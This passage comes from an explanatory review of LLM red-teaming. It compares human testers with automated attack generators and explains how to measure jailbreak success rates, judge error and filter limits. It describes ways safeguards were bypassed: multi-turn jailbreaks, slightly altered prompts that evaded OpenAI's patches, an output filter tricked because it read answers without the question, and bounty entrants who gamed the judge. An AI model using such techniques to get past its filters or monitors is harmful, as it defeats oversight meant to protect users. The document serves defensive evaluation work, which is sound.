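If testers tell a developer about a weakness before they publish it, the developer has time to fix it. Mindgard told OpenAI about the joke prompt in May 2026 and received only an automated reply, according to MyJoyOnline. Mindgard's researchers believe OpenAI then tried to block the prompt, but they could easily get around the change. OpenAI added further safeguards after the BBC contacted it, but small alterations to the prompt still produced disturbing pictures. A filter that blocks one published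 prompt may still miss similar ones, so a useful report to a developer would include varied examples of the same weakness.

Testers differ in how they share their work. Kharlapenko and colleagues say they coordinate with affected companies before publication, and Infobae reports that White Circle shared its results with some AI laboratories through mutual contacts. Help Net Security's *Automated LLM red teaming gets a learning layer* reports that the researchers who developed a method for adaptively combining attacks recommend disclosure to developers and give only verified researchers access to their trained models.

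Dreadnode did not contact Meta before publishing outputs that included malicious code and steps for making chemicals. Dheekonda said the work was for awareness and research, and argued more generally that the attack techniques were already public. The second point is a reasonable defence of describing the techniques, but not of publishing the dangerous outputs, which a reader could use without attacking any model.

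White Circle plans to release its code and some of its judging criteria, but not the strategies it discovered, the final prompts or the unsafe images. Withholding this material makes misuse harder, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the individual successes. They can rerun the search, but the companies may have changed their products by then, so a different success rate wouldn't show whether the original figure was wrong.

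## Automated generation compared with human testers

Researchers have mostly compared generators with other generators. The comparisons described so far put human testers at a disadvantage. Perez and colleagues reused questions that people had written for other chatbots, and Hong and colleagues gave 16 people five minutes each. Other exercises gave people time, pay and a target of their own, but few also ran a generator against the same target.

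### What crowdworkers found in 2022

Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, paid 324 US crowdworkers to talk to an AI assistant and "make the AI behave badly". The researchers gave the workers a few example topics but no definition of harm, and otherwise let them choose what to try. The assistant offered two replies to each message and the worker picked the more harmful one, so each message had two chances to produce a failure.

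The workers made 38,961 attacks and rated about 35% of them successful. Reviewers then sorted a sample of 1,000 by topic. The most common topics were discrimination, hate speech, violence, bullying, and unethical but non-violent behaviour such as lying. The last kind succeeded more often than the other four, perhaps because those attacks were subtler. Many attacks fitted none of the listed topics, so a generator working from the same list might never have produced them.

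Human testers also missed some kinds of attack. The models were trained on computer code as well as ordinary text, but nobody asked them for a harmful program. Anthropic's staff, testing informally, found a successful type of attack that none of the crowdworkers had tried. Ganguli and colleagues could have suggested more topics in the instructions, but they worried that this would limit the workers' creativity.

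About 50 workers supplied 80% of the attacks, or roughly 600 each. Some of them, paid by the task, repeatedly submitted the same sentence with a word or two changed, much as a generator can keep producing variants of one prompt that works. People also disagreed about what counted as a success. When three reviewers reread the conversations and gave yes-or-no verdicts, their agreement had a kappa of only 0.55.

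These models had no separate filter, but one version had something similar. It wrote 16 answers to every message, and a second model scored them and returned the two it rated least harmful. This version was the hardest to attack by the workers' own ratings, although Ganguli and colleagues thought it often stayed harmless by being evasive.

### Thirty minutes and several messages

*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) compared experienced red-teamers with six automated methods. The targets were four versions of Meta's Llama 3 8B, each with a different defence built in. Two of the defences, RR and CYGNET, alter the model's internal activity. LAT trains the model to withstand disturbances to that activity, and DERTA trains it to break off a harmful answer partway through. Li and colleagues added no guard models or other filters.

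Human testers tried to get harmful answers to 240 requests from HarmBench. Up to three people attempted each request, for up to 30 minutes each, without seeing one another's work. An attempt counted as a success only if both a human reviewer and GPT-4o approved it. The automated methods sent only one message per attempt.

| Defence | People, several messages | Best automated method | Any of the six automated methods |
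|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 5.4% | 8.3% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 35.0% | 68.3% |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0% (earlier study) | 0% (earlier study) |

Li and colleagues published 537 of the successful conversations, containing 2,912 prompts, as a dataset called Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks. It also includes conversations from a smaller test on biology questions.

The comparison changes both the tester and the number of messages. About 92% of the successful HarmBench attacks took more than one message. If the single-message share was the same for all four defences, people succeeded with one message on about 4% of requests against RR and 6% against LAT. The automated methods combined did slightly better. People may still be better than machines at writing single messages, since these testers could continue a conversation and had little reason to finish in one message.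 But the extra messages probably explain much of the gap.

To separate the two effects, researchers would also have to test people limited to one message and generators allowed several. Li and colleagues suggest the first test as future work. They left out a known automated method that uses several messages because its developers had not yet released the code.

More importantly for an operator, CYGNET looked safer than RR under automated attack, but people got past CYGNET more often than RR. The CYGNET figures for automated attacks come from another study with a different set-up, so this comparison is suggestive, not conclusive. Li and colleagues also found that the automated methods had more trouble than people with some types of request, such as harassment.

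Better automation can close much of the gap with human testers. The six methods ran with default settings. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) instead adapted automated attacks to 12 defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. They also ran a contest with over 500 participants, in which people succeeded in every scenario they faced.

### Filters trained on generated prompts

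The case closest to filter testing is a pair of filters that Anthropic built to stop its models from helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One filter checks inputs, and the other checks outputs and can stop an answer midway. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained both on text that language models had written. They began with a "constitution", a list of allowed and forbidden subjects. A model without safety training wrote requests and answers for each subject, and the researchers translated and paraphrased them. A generator also wrote new attacks from descriptions of known techniques.

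Filters of this kind were then tested both by people and with generated prompts, though not always in the same version. Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives the results of the public demo.

| Test | Filters | Attackers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug bounty | Prototype for all four weapon types | 183 active people, about 4,720 hours | No universal jailbreak |
| Automated test | Improved version, chemical weapons only | 10,000 generated prompts | 86% succeeded without filters, 4.4% with them |
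| Public demo, February 2025 | Chemical weapons only | 339 people, about 3,700 hours | One universal jailbreak, one borderline case |

A universal jailbreak is a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly every question in a field. Sharma and colleagues concentrated on these because someone building a weapon would need many correct answers in a row. The programmer Simon Willison objected that a strategy which worked on only some of the questions would also reveal worrying gaps. The bounty results support him. None of the 113 reports had answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gives, but nine had answers to more than six.

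The prototype that withstood the bounty refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so few companies could have used it. The improved version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. Human testers' failure to break the prototype is therefore weak evidence of how well the improved version would resist them.

The automated test also has weaknesses. Sharma and colleagues built its prompts from published jailbreaks, attacks their staff had found, and techniques for rewriting text. They kept only prompts that worked on a model without safety training, which helps explain why 86% succeeded against Claude without filters. They also used these prompts to set the filters' thresholds. This could make the filters look slightly better than they are, but the effect is probably small because they set only two thresholds and used thousands of prompts.

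### What the generated tests missed

No single technique in the automated test got answers to all ten questions. Sharma and colleagues took this as a sign that the improved filters would stop universal jailbreaks. The filters held for the first five days of the demo, but on the sixth and seventh days, four entrants got answers to all eight of its questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

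Anthropic points out that the demo made attacks easier than in reality. Participants could learn at once from an automated judge whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week. These are fair reasons to expect a universal jailbreak to take longer to find in practice, but they don't justify the inference from the automated test.

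Human testers also found faults outside the filters. One bounty report looked like a universal jailbreak until Anthropic discovered that its own software had kept showing up to 128 tokens after the output filter flagged the answer. A test that only compares a filter's labels with the true ones would miss this fault, because the label was right. Sharma and colleagues also concluded that the highest-scoring reports had mostly exploited the judge, earning points for answers that were far less useful than an unguarded model's.

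Sharma and colleagues later reran a random tenth of the bounty prompts on several set-ups. Only about 16% drew a harmful answer from a model with no safety training, compared with 14% for Claude alone and 0.5% with both prototype filters. The first figure was probably low because people had changed their questions so much to get past the filters that they no longer asked for anything dangerous. ALICE sometimes softened its text in the same way. Most of the human prompts were therefore poor attacks, and an average over all of them would hide the few good ones.

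### Later filters

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to get past the earlier filters. One worked because the output filter read each answer without the question, so it could miss a harmful meaning that depended on both. The next filter read the question and answer together. A third system saved money by sending only suspicious exchanges to its larger filter, and the final one also used signals from inside the protected model.

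Human testers attacked all four systems, again with questions about weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got a system to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gave.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 100,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
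| Separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 1.87 | 0.073% |
| Question and answer read together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.038% |
| Two filters in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.88 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.050% |

The final system had the lowest rate, and none of its testers found a universal jailbreak in about 1,736 hours. But that rate is based on only one vulnerability. If the final system were as weak as the one before it, and each attempt had an independent chance of success, testers would still find one vulnerability or none nearly half the time. Even at the first system's rate, they would do so about one time in nine. The questions, the rewards and the guarded model also changed between some of the tests, so the improvement is plausible but poorly measured.

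Cunningham and colleagues also reused human attacks to compare new filter designs. They collected about 7,000 exchanges from earlier human testing, all from testers whose work had not been used to train the filters. This gives an operator a quick, repeatable test with human wording, but it probably underestimates the danger because the testers wrote their prompts to get past a different filter.

### Instructions affect both kinds of test

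Human testers and automated generators usually receive different instructions, so comparing the two also means comparing their instructions. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods, 38 of them manual and 190 automated. They found that the instructions differed in 13 ways, including length, the examples given and whether harm was defined. Instructions for people usually state an objective and often list things not to do. Instructions for models tend to assign a role, and many tell the model to ignore ethical limits.

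Feffer and colleagues then ran a simulation to find out how much the wording matters. They took five sets of instructions that organisations had written for human testers, including the set from Ganguli and colleagues' exercise. A language model rewrote each set to name one of three harms (physical, psychological, or loss of autonomy) at three levels of detail, producing 45 versions. The same model wrote 100 attacks from each version and refined them with PAIR against five open models. Of the 22,500 attempts, 20,812 gave usable results.

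Instructions that named a harm broadly succeeded 18.3% of the time, narrower ones 16.1%, and the most specific ones 17.3%. The most specific instructions had the highest success rate of the three for psychological harm, at 22.7%, but the lowest for the other two harms. One of the specific physical harms was making a poison, a request that well-guarded models are likely to refuse.

Instructions with worked examples succeeded 21.7% of the time, compared with 14.4% for those without. Instructions that defined harm succeeded less often than those that didn't, at 15.1% against 18.7%. Short and long instructions, at 18.0% and 19.2%, did better than medium-length ones, at 14.9%. The result for examples fits the case for few-shot prompting, but it is weaker evidence than the number of attempts suggests. Feffer and colleagues did not add or remove examples, and judging by the averages, only about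 two of the five original sets contained any. Any other difference between those two sets and the rest could explain the result.

Changing the harm named in the instructions shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, almost as much as changing the target model (1.31). From a starting rate of 17%, those factors would give success rates of about 20% and 21%. Feffer and colleagues conclude that the person who writes the instructions largely decides which harms a test covers. The modest differences in success rate don't establish that conclusion, but the missing code attacks in Ganguli and colleagues' exercise are a good example of it. The simulation had no human testers or filter, so it can't show how much the same changes would affect people.

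### Cost, skill and repeatability

Ganguli and colleagues paid most of their workers $7.50 to $9.50 for five conversations. At that rate, all 38,961 conversations would have cost roughly $58,000 to $74,000. Specialists cost more, and Anthropic paid out $95,000 in its bounty, or about $20 for each estimated hour, not counting the staff who ran it. Li and colleagues could have needed up to 360 hours of work to test a single defence, with three testers each spending 30 minutes on each of 240 requests. They describe human testing as orders of magnitude more costly than current automated attacks, though the lower cost is useful only if the attacks work.

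Skilled testers are also scarce. In *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, Kahn (2026) reports that fewer people are now both able and willing to attack the leading models. The top performer in the company's original contest was a lawyer from Melbourne who happened to be good at it. The new contest, which has $300,000 in prizes, involves attacking agents and requires more technical knowledge. Subject knowledge matters too. When Li and colleagues asked testers to recover biology knowledge that developers had tried to remove from a model, 30 minutes was too short because none of the testers had technical experience in biosecurity. With no time limit, they still succeeded on 51.2% of 43 questions, twice the 25.6% for the six automated methods combined.

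According to *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026), automation cuts time and cost and makes testing more consistent and comprehensive. It does make testing more consistent, since a tester can run the same generator on two versions of a filter, while people learn, get bored and leave. But it's doubtful that automated testing is more comprehensive. A generator can easily write prompts for every category on a list, yet in Li and colleagues' study, six automated methods together missed most of the weaknesses that people found in RR and LAT.

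Using human testers doesn't guarantee a realistic test either. Holding a conversation is closer to how people use a chatbot than sending one polished message, but crowdworkers paid by the task want to finish quickly, and contestants want to satisfy the judge.

### Using people and generators together

The best evidence for a mixed procedure comes from the third of Anthropic's four systems, which uses two filters in sequence. Bounty participants made 569,000 attempts without finding a universal jailbreak, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the bounty found some, with substantial effort and automated tools. It is unclear how much the tools contributed, because these experts may have been more skilled than the participants or have spent longer on the task.

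Some evidence also supports dividing the work between people and generators. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes manual testing as critical for finding new kinds of attack, which fits what happened in Anthropic's demo. A generator can then produce many variants of each attack, as Sharma and colleagues did when they put attacks found by their staff into the automated test. People are then needed to check the results, as with RabakBench.

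No study described here compares people alone, a generator alone, and people using a generator on the same filter, with equal budgets and the same judge. An operator could run a small version of this comparison by randomly assigning half of a team of testers to use a generator and counting the distinct weaknesses each half finds in a week.

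## How far a measured success rate can be trusted

Comparing two filters, or a generator with a team of people, usually means comparing two success rates. A success rate depends on the target, but also on the judge, the number of attempts and the choice of prompts, and any of these three can change it by more than a real improvement in a filter would. *Comparison requires valid measurement* argues that many published claims about which attack is stronger, or which system is safer, don't follow from the success rates they are based on. Simple formulas show how large each effect can be. The numbers in the worked examples are illustrative unless they come from a named study.

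### Judge error

Suppose 2% of attacks really succeed. The judge recognises 90% of these successes (its *sensitivity*) but also flags 5% of the failures (its *false-alarm rate*). The tester then sees

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate

which gives 0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.067, or 6.7%. Out of 10,000 attempts, the judge flags 180 of the 200 real successes and 490 of the 9,800 failures. About 73% of the reported successes are therefore false, even though the judge is right about 95% of the attempts. The classifier that objected to Llama 2's reply about cats made false alarms of this kind.

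The error is largest, relative to the true rate, when real successes are rare, so a well-protected system can look much weaker than it is. This judge overstates any true rate below one third and understates any rate above it. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge with the same sensitivity and a false-alarm rate of 30%, which overstates every true rate below 75%.

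*SARSteer* (2025), which presents a defence for models that process audio, checked its judge against people who labelled 500 responses without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge had wrongly flagged 43 responses and missed 3. All 43 began with a clear refusal, then explained the danger or suggested something harmless. The paper treats its success rates as upper bounds, which is reasonable for the sample as a whole. But a defence that leads a model to explain its refusals would cause more false alarms than one that leads to curt refusals, so differences between defences are harder to interpret.

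### Correcting the rate with human labels

A tester who knows the judge's two error rates can work backwards to the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

In the example, the corrected success rate is (0.067 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.02. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect test, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language-model judges.

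To find the error rates, people label a sample of the target's answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. The sample has to include answers that the judge passed, or nobody will discover the successes it missed. Lee and colleagues also account for the uncertainty in these estimates. Leaving out some small adjustments, their standard error for the corrected rate θ is

√[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² · f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ² · s(1 − s)/m₁ ] ÷ (s − f)

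where p is the observed rate over n attempts, f is the false-alarm rate measured on m₀ labelled failures, and s is the sensitivity measured on m₁ labelled successes.

With 10,000 attempts, 500 labelled failures and 100 labelled successes, the corrected rate is 2% with a 95% margin of error of about 2.3 percentage points, so the true rate could be zero. Labelling 5,000 failures instead of 500 reduces the margin to about 0.9 points. Labelling more successes barely changes it, because almost all the uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten answers of each kind first, then using the results to decide how to divide the remaining labelling.

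It takes less work to check only the flagged answers and multiply the observed rate by the share that people confirm, as Kharlapenko and colleagues did for most harms in the RISE study. In the example this gives 6.7% × 180/670, or 1.8%, which is slightly too low because it leaves out the 20 successes the judge missed.

The full correction fails when the judge is weak, because its divisor, s − f, is then small. The divisor is 0.85 in the example, but if it were 0.1, any error in the numerator would become ten times as large. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that a correction based on a judge's error rates for one system's answers can also be wrong for another's. In its case study, a judge graded two models' answers to biology questions, and the divisor was 0.38 for one model but only 0.09 for the other. A correction that assumed the same error rates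 for both ranked the worse model higher with high confidence. Although these were exam answers, the same mistake could reverse a comparison of two filtered chatbots.

A judge that is equally accurate on two systems can still make one look easier to attack than the other. *Comparison requires valid measurement* describes a hypothetical judge that is right about 80% of the answers from each system. Attacks succeed half the time on both, but the measured rates are 46% for the first and 60% for the second, because the judge misses more successes on the first and counts more failures as successes on the second. Error rates can also differ between types of harm. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) finds that language-model judges are better at recognising explicit violence than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. An accuracy figure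 from one category may therefore be badly wrong for another.

### Are judges no better than a coin flip?

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), the most pessimistic audit, ran five kinds of attack on four open models, using 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, and collected 6,642 human labels. On a balanced selection of answers, four judges, including Llama Guard 3, were right only slightly more than half the time.

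The audit's result applies to unusually difficult answers. Annotators labelled only answers that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged, which removed most of the plain refusals that almost any judge would recognise. They also counted an answer as harmful if it was an attempt to comply, even if its instructions would not work. A judge that looks for usable information would disagree with them about such answers. The audit is good evidence that judges are unreliable on ambiguous answers, but not that they are right only half the time on everything a target produces.

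The paper reports 1,437 harmful answers and 5,205 harmless ones, but gives these as 78% and 22%, so either the counts or the percentages are swapped. The counts seem more likely to be right, since the paper also reports fewer answers at each higher level of harm. If so, only about 22% of StrongREJECT's flags were correct.

Asking several judges to vote doesn't necessarily help. On some requests the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong according to the human labels.

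### Prompts with the wrong label

A test of the filter alone needs no judge, but wrong labels, such as those in the toxic half of ToxiGen, can distort the measured miss rate as badly as a poor judge distorts an attack success rate. Suppose a filter misses 5% of harmful prompts and correctly passes 95% of harmless ones. If 10% of the prompts in a "harmful" test set are really harmless, the tester records a miss rate of 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 95% = 14%, and most of those recorded misses are harmless prompts that the filter was right to pass.

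*Comparison requires valid measurement* found this problem in Chu and colleagues' published set of 160 requests, which were supposed to break AI companies' usage rules. One request in the adult-content category asked for tips on using dating apps. In the paper's assessment, answering one of the ten political requests would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. Chu and colleagues had reported success rates above 80% for political requests on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and had treated this as a failure to enforce that policy.

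### Repeated attempts

If each attempt has probability p of success, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

An attack with a 2% chance of success per attempt has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 150 independent attempts. A success rate per attempt therefore can't be compared with a success rate per goal, such as the HarmBench results for Adaptive Instruction Composition, which allowed up to 150 attempts at each goal.

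Some published comparisons are misleading because they gave one method more attempts per request than another. The developers of a method called Generation Exploitation reported a success rate of 89% on Llama 2 13B, compared with 31% for an older method, GCG. *Comparison requires valid measurement* points out that they had sampled 392 answers per request for their own method and one for GCG. If each answer had a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 would succeed about 98% of the time.

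The researchers also sent harmful requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, with no jailbreak but with a high sampling temperature, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In Chu and colleagues' study, the best of 17 jailbreaks reached 88% on the same model, and most of the others stayed below 60%. The comparison is rough because the judges differed, but a method that takes the best of many attempts should at least have to beat simple repetition.

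Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a target never produces a harmful answer, but the judge wrongly flags 1% of its answers as harmful. If these errors are independent and each request is tried 150 times, the judge will record at least one success for about 78% of requests. At an error rate of 5%, it will do so for almost every request.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* found signs of this with Best-of-N, a method that randomly changes a request's characters and can try thousands of versions. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest raw success rate, but the lowest once the researchers multiplied each method's rate by its judge's precision. This correction is as rough as the similar one in the RISE study. *A Coin Flip for Safety* sensibly recommends collecting several flagged answers for each request instead of stopping at the first.

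A filter normally gives the same text the same label every time, so repeating a test of the filter alone is useful only if the prompt changes. Repeating a test of the whole system is useful even with the same prompt, because the model's answers vary.

### Predicting the result of more attempts

The formula for repeated attempts assumes that every request is equally likely to succeed. Suppose a test contains 100 requests and 2% of attempts succeed overall. If every request has a 2% chance per attempt, about 95 of them will succeed at least once in 150 attempts each. If two requests always succeed and the other 98 never do, only those two will succeed, regardless of the number of attempts.

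Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, estimate how the chances vary between requests and use the result to predict longer tests. Their preferred formula is

S(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − S(n)) · (n / N)^α

where S(n) is the share of requests that succeeded within n attempts, and N is the larger number of attempts. They estimate α from the number of successes on each request, and a larger α means that the success rate rises faster. If 40% of requests succeeded within 100 attempts and α is 0.3, the formula predicts about 70% after 1,000.

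In a test on 159 HarmBench requests with three attack methods, two target models and two judges, predictions based on 100 attempts per request missed the success rate after 1,000 attempts by an average of 1.7 percentage points. A simpler method that used each request's observed success rate was off by an average of 12.0 points. It assumes that a request with no successes in 100 attempts will never succeed.

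The ranking of methods can change with the number of attempts. On GPT-4.1-mini, a method that randomly alters letters did worse than ADV-LLM, a trained generator, on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. After 1,000 attempts, its success rate was 92.6%, compared with 75.2% for ADV-LLM. However, Feng and colleagues count whatever the judge flags, so their predictions include any false alarms that accumulate over repeated attempts.

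### When a test finds no failures

If a filter's true miss rate is p, the probability that it catches all of n independent harmful prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper 95% confidence limit on p of about 3/n. A filter that catches all 300 prompts in a test could still miss up to about 1% of similar prompts.

Drug researchers use the same rule for side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30 people, and warns that seeing no cases doesn't show that a drug is harmless. It also tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects. For an AI system, this means asking what share of real failures the judge recognises. If it recognises only half, the limit doubles to about 6/n.

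*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also applies to subgroups. If only 50 of the 300 prompts concern self-harm, the limit for self-harm is about 6%. Near-duplicates also make the evidence weaker than it looks. If the 300 prompts are six paraphrases each of 50 ideas, and the filter always treats paraphrases alike, there are only 50 independent tests.

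Very rare failures can still matter in a widely used product. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) gives one in a million as an example of a probability too low for a small test to detect. At that rate, a service that produces ten million answers a day would produce about ten unsafe ones. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) finds such rare harmful outputs in models that seemed safe, and proposes estimating their probability with the help of a deliberately unsafe version of the model. This method needs fewer samples than waiting for the original model to fail, but it requires access to the model's weights and still depends on a judge to decide which outputs are harmful.

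Without a method of this kind, a tester would need about three million independent tests without a failure to support the claim that the failure rate is below one in a million. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) states that for any maximum number of independent tests, there is a harm rate below which finding no failures is not informative evidence of safety, even if the prompts are very diverse. This threshold applies to the harm rate under a particular scoring rule, so a judge that also counts borderline answers may find failures where another finds none.

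The 3/n limit holds only for prompts drawn from the same distribution as the test, and an attacker doesn't draw prompts at random. If one prompt in a million gets past a filter, a random test of 300 will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who finds it can use it repeatedly. Anthropic's generated tests found no single technique that got answers to all the weapons questions, but a person found one within a week of the public demo. A test without failures can support a claim about ordinary use if its prompts resemble ordinary use, but not a claim about what a determined attacker will find.

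### Prompts chosen because they worked

Many generated test sets contain only prompts that fooled a particular system. Suppose a tester has 1,000 harmful prompts, half in slang and half in formal language, and keeps the 50 that fooled filter A.

| | Slang prompts missed | Formal prompts missed | Miss rate on all 1,000 | Miss rate on the 50 kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 50 of 500 | 0 of 500 | 5% | 100% |
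| Filter B | 0 of 500 | 100 of 500 | 10% | 0% |

Replacing filter A with filter B would double the number of missed prompts overall, even though A looks useless and B looks perfect on the selected set. The selected prompts are still useful for repairing A, because they show that it has trouble with slang.

Real systems often make overlapping mistakes, so choosing examples that one system gets wrong can make the others look worse too. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports judges' accuracy on answers that all the other judges had mislabelled. Three judges were right about 51% to 59% of answers overall, but only 17% to 30% of these. Some of the overlap may come from mistakes in the human labels, since a wrong label makes every judge that classifies the answer correctly look mistaken.

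Selecting prompts that worked once also exaggerates success when the target's answers vary. If 1,000 prompts each have a 2% chance of working, about 20 will succeed on the first attempt. A tester could keep those 20 and report that they all worked, but each still has only a 2% chance of working on the next attempt. Testers can avoid this error by choosing the prompts first and then measuring them on a fresh run, much as RISE did when it froze its best strategies before the final 1,500 requests.

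### Tests that age

If a filter has seen a share c of the test prompts in training, its measured recall is

measured recall = c × recall on seen prompts + (1 − c) × recall on new prompts

If a filter was trained on half the prompts in a test set, and catches 98% of those but only 70% of new ones, it will score 84% on the full set. An operator who relies on this score will expect 16% of new attacks to get through, when the real figure is 30%.

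Outsiders rarely know c, so they can't correct for it. They can compare the old prompts with new ones that cover the same harms in a similar style and contain the same share of harmless prompts. Young's comparison of public and new prompts didn't meet these conditions.

Keeping a test set private slows this ageing but doesn't stop it. If a developer tests twenty versions of a filter on the same private set and releases the one with the best score, that score will probably be too high because the set influenced the choice. The final score should come from prompts that nobody has used to choose a version or set its threshold. Generating new prompts for each test, as Deniz and colleagues do, helps only if the generator doesn't repeat old patterns.

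### Theoretical limits of filtering

More testing can reduce uncertainty about a filter, but some harmful prompts may be impossible for a practical filter to recognise. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves several results about what a filter outside a model can detect.

Their main result is about input filters. They assume that the filter runs much faster than the model it protects, and that it must accept a varied supply of innocent prompts. The second assumption rules out the trivial solution of blocking everything, which would have beaten every filter's average on RabakBench. They also assume that time-lock puzzles exist, which are cryptographic problems that take at least a certain amount of time to solve.

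Under these assumptions, there is a model and a source of harmful prompts for it that no filter of this kind can distinguish from innocent ones. Further results, which assume that the model cooperates with the attacker, extend the limit to much more powerful filters. Ball and colleagues also show that letting a filter edit prompts as well as reject them doesn't always solve the problem.

For output filters, they prove that a model and a definition of harm exist for which no efficient filter, even one with more computing time than the model, can distinguish harmful answers from safe ones. This applies only when harm is difficult to recognise, because, as they acknowledge, an output filter is trivial to build if anyone can easily check whether an answer is harmful. A business plan with a hidden discriminatory effect is closer to the difficult case than an openly abusive message.

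These results show only that some such models exist. Ball and colleagues concede that the model in their main proof may behave in a contrived way, but note that attacks on other software have exploited weaknesses that once seemed artificial. They conclude that filters outside a model can't make it safe. This is justified as a warning against guarantees, but too strong as a description of every system. The proofs don't show how many real attacks Llama Guard or any other filter would miss, and a filter can prevent a great deal of harm without catching everything.

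The main result also doesn't cover filters as powerful as the model, although Ball and colleagues ask how anyone would make such a filter trustworthy. Filters that can inspect the model's internal activity, like the final system Cunningham and colleagues tested, aren't covered either. Both designs may still fail for other reasons.

### What a sound report should state

A success rate is useful to other people only if they can see how the tester produced it. *Comparison requires valid measurement* recommends defining success precisely, checking that the prompts match this definition, comparing only rates with the same meaning, and reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each target and attack method. Fiedler recommends reporting the difference between the judge's sensitivity and false-alarm rate for each target, and how much that difference varies between targets. A generator can also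 find more successes by running for longer, so Hu and colleagues fix their computing budget at 10,000 generated prompts per policy.

The book club from the first section could report a test of its spoiler filter and chatbot like this, with invented figures:

| What to state | The club's entry |
|---|---|
| Target and version | The March version of the filter, tested alone, then together with the chatbot |
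| Threshold | 0.6, the same as in the live group chat |
| Prompts | 400 generated messages that members confirmed as spoilers |
| Attempts | One per message for the filter, 20 per message for the filter and chatbot together |
| Filter result | 40 of 400 spoilers missed (10%, with a 95% interval of about 7% to 13%) |
| Judge accuracy on the chatbot's replies | 90% sensitivity on 100 labelled spoilers, 5% false alarms on 500 labelled harmless replies |
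| False positives | 12 of 400 harmless messages about the same novels flagged (3%) |
| Held-out set | 18 of 100 real spoilers missed (18%), all posted after the club had chosen its threshold |

The harmless messages concern the same novels as the spoilers, so the filter can't do well just by flagging every mention of a gardener. Readers can also see from the number of attempts that a result for the whole system may be a rate per message over 20 tries. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the judge would wrongly record at least one spoiler for about 64% of messages even if the chatbot never revealed anything, so members would have to check the replies it flagged.

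The held-out spoilers give a better estimate of how often the filter will miss spoilers in the group chat, because they came from members and weren't used to set up the filter. But there are only 100 of them, so the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 27%.
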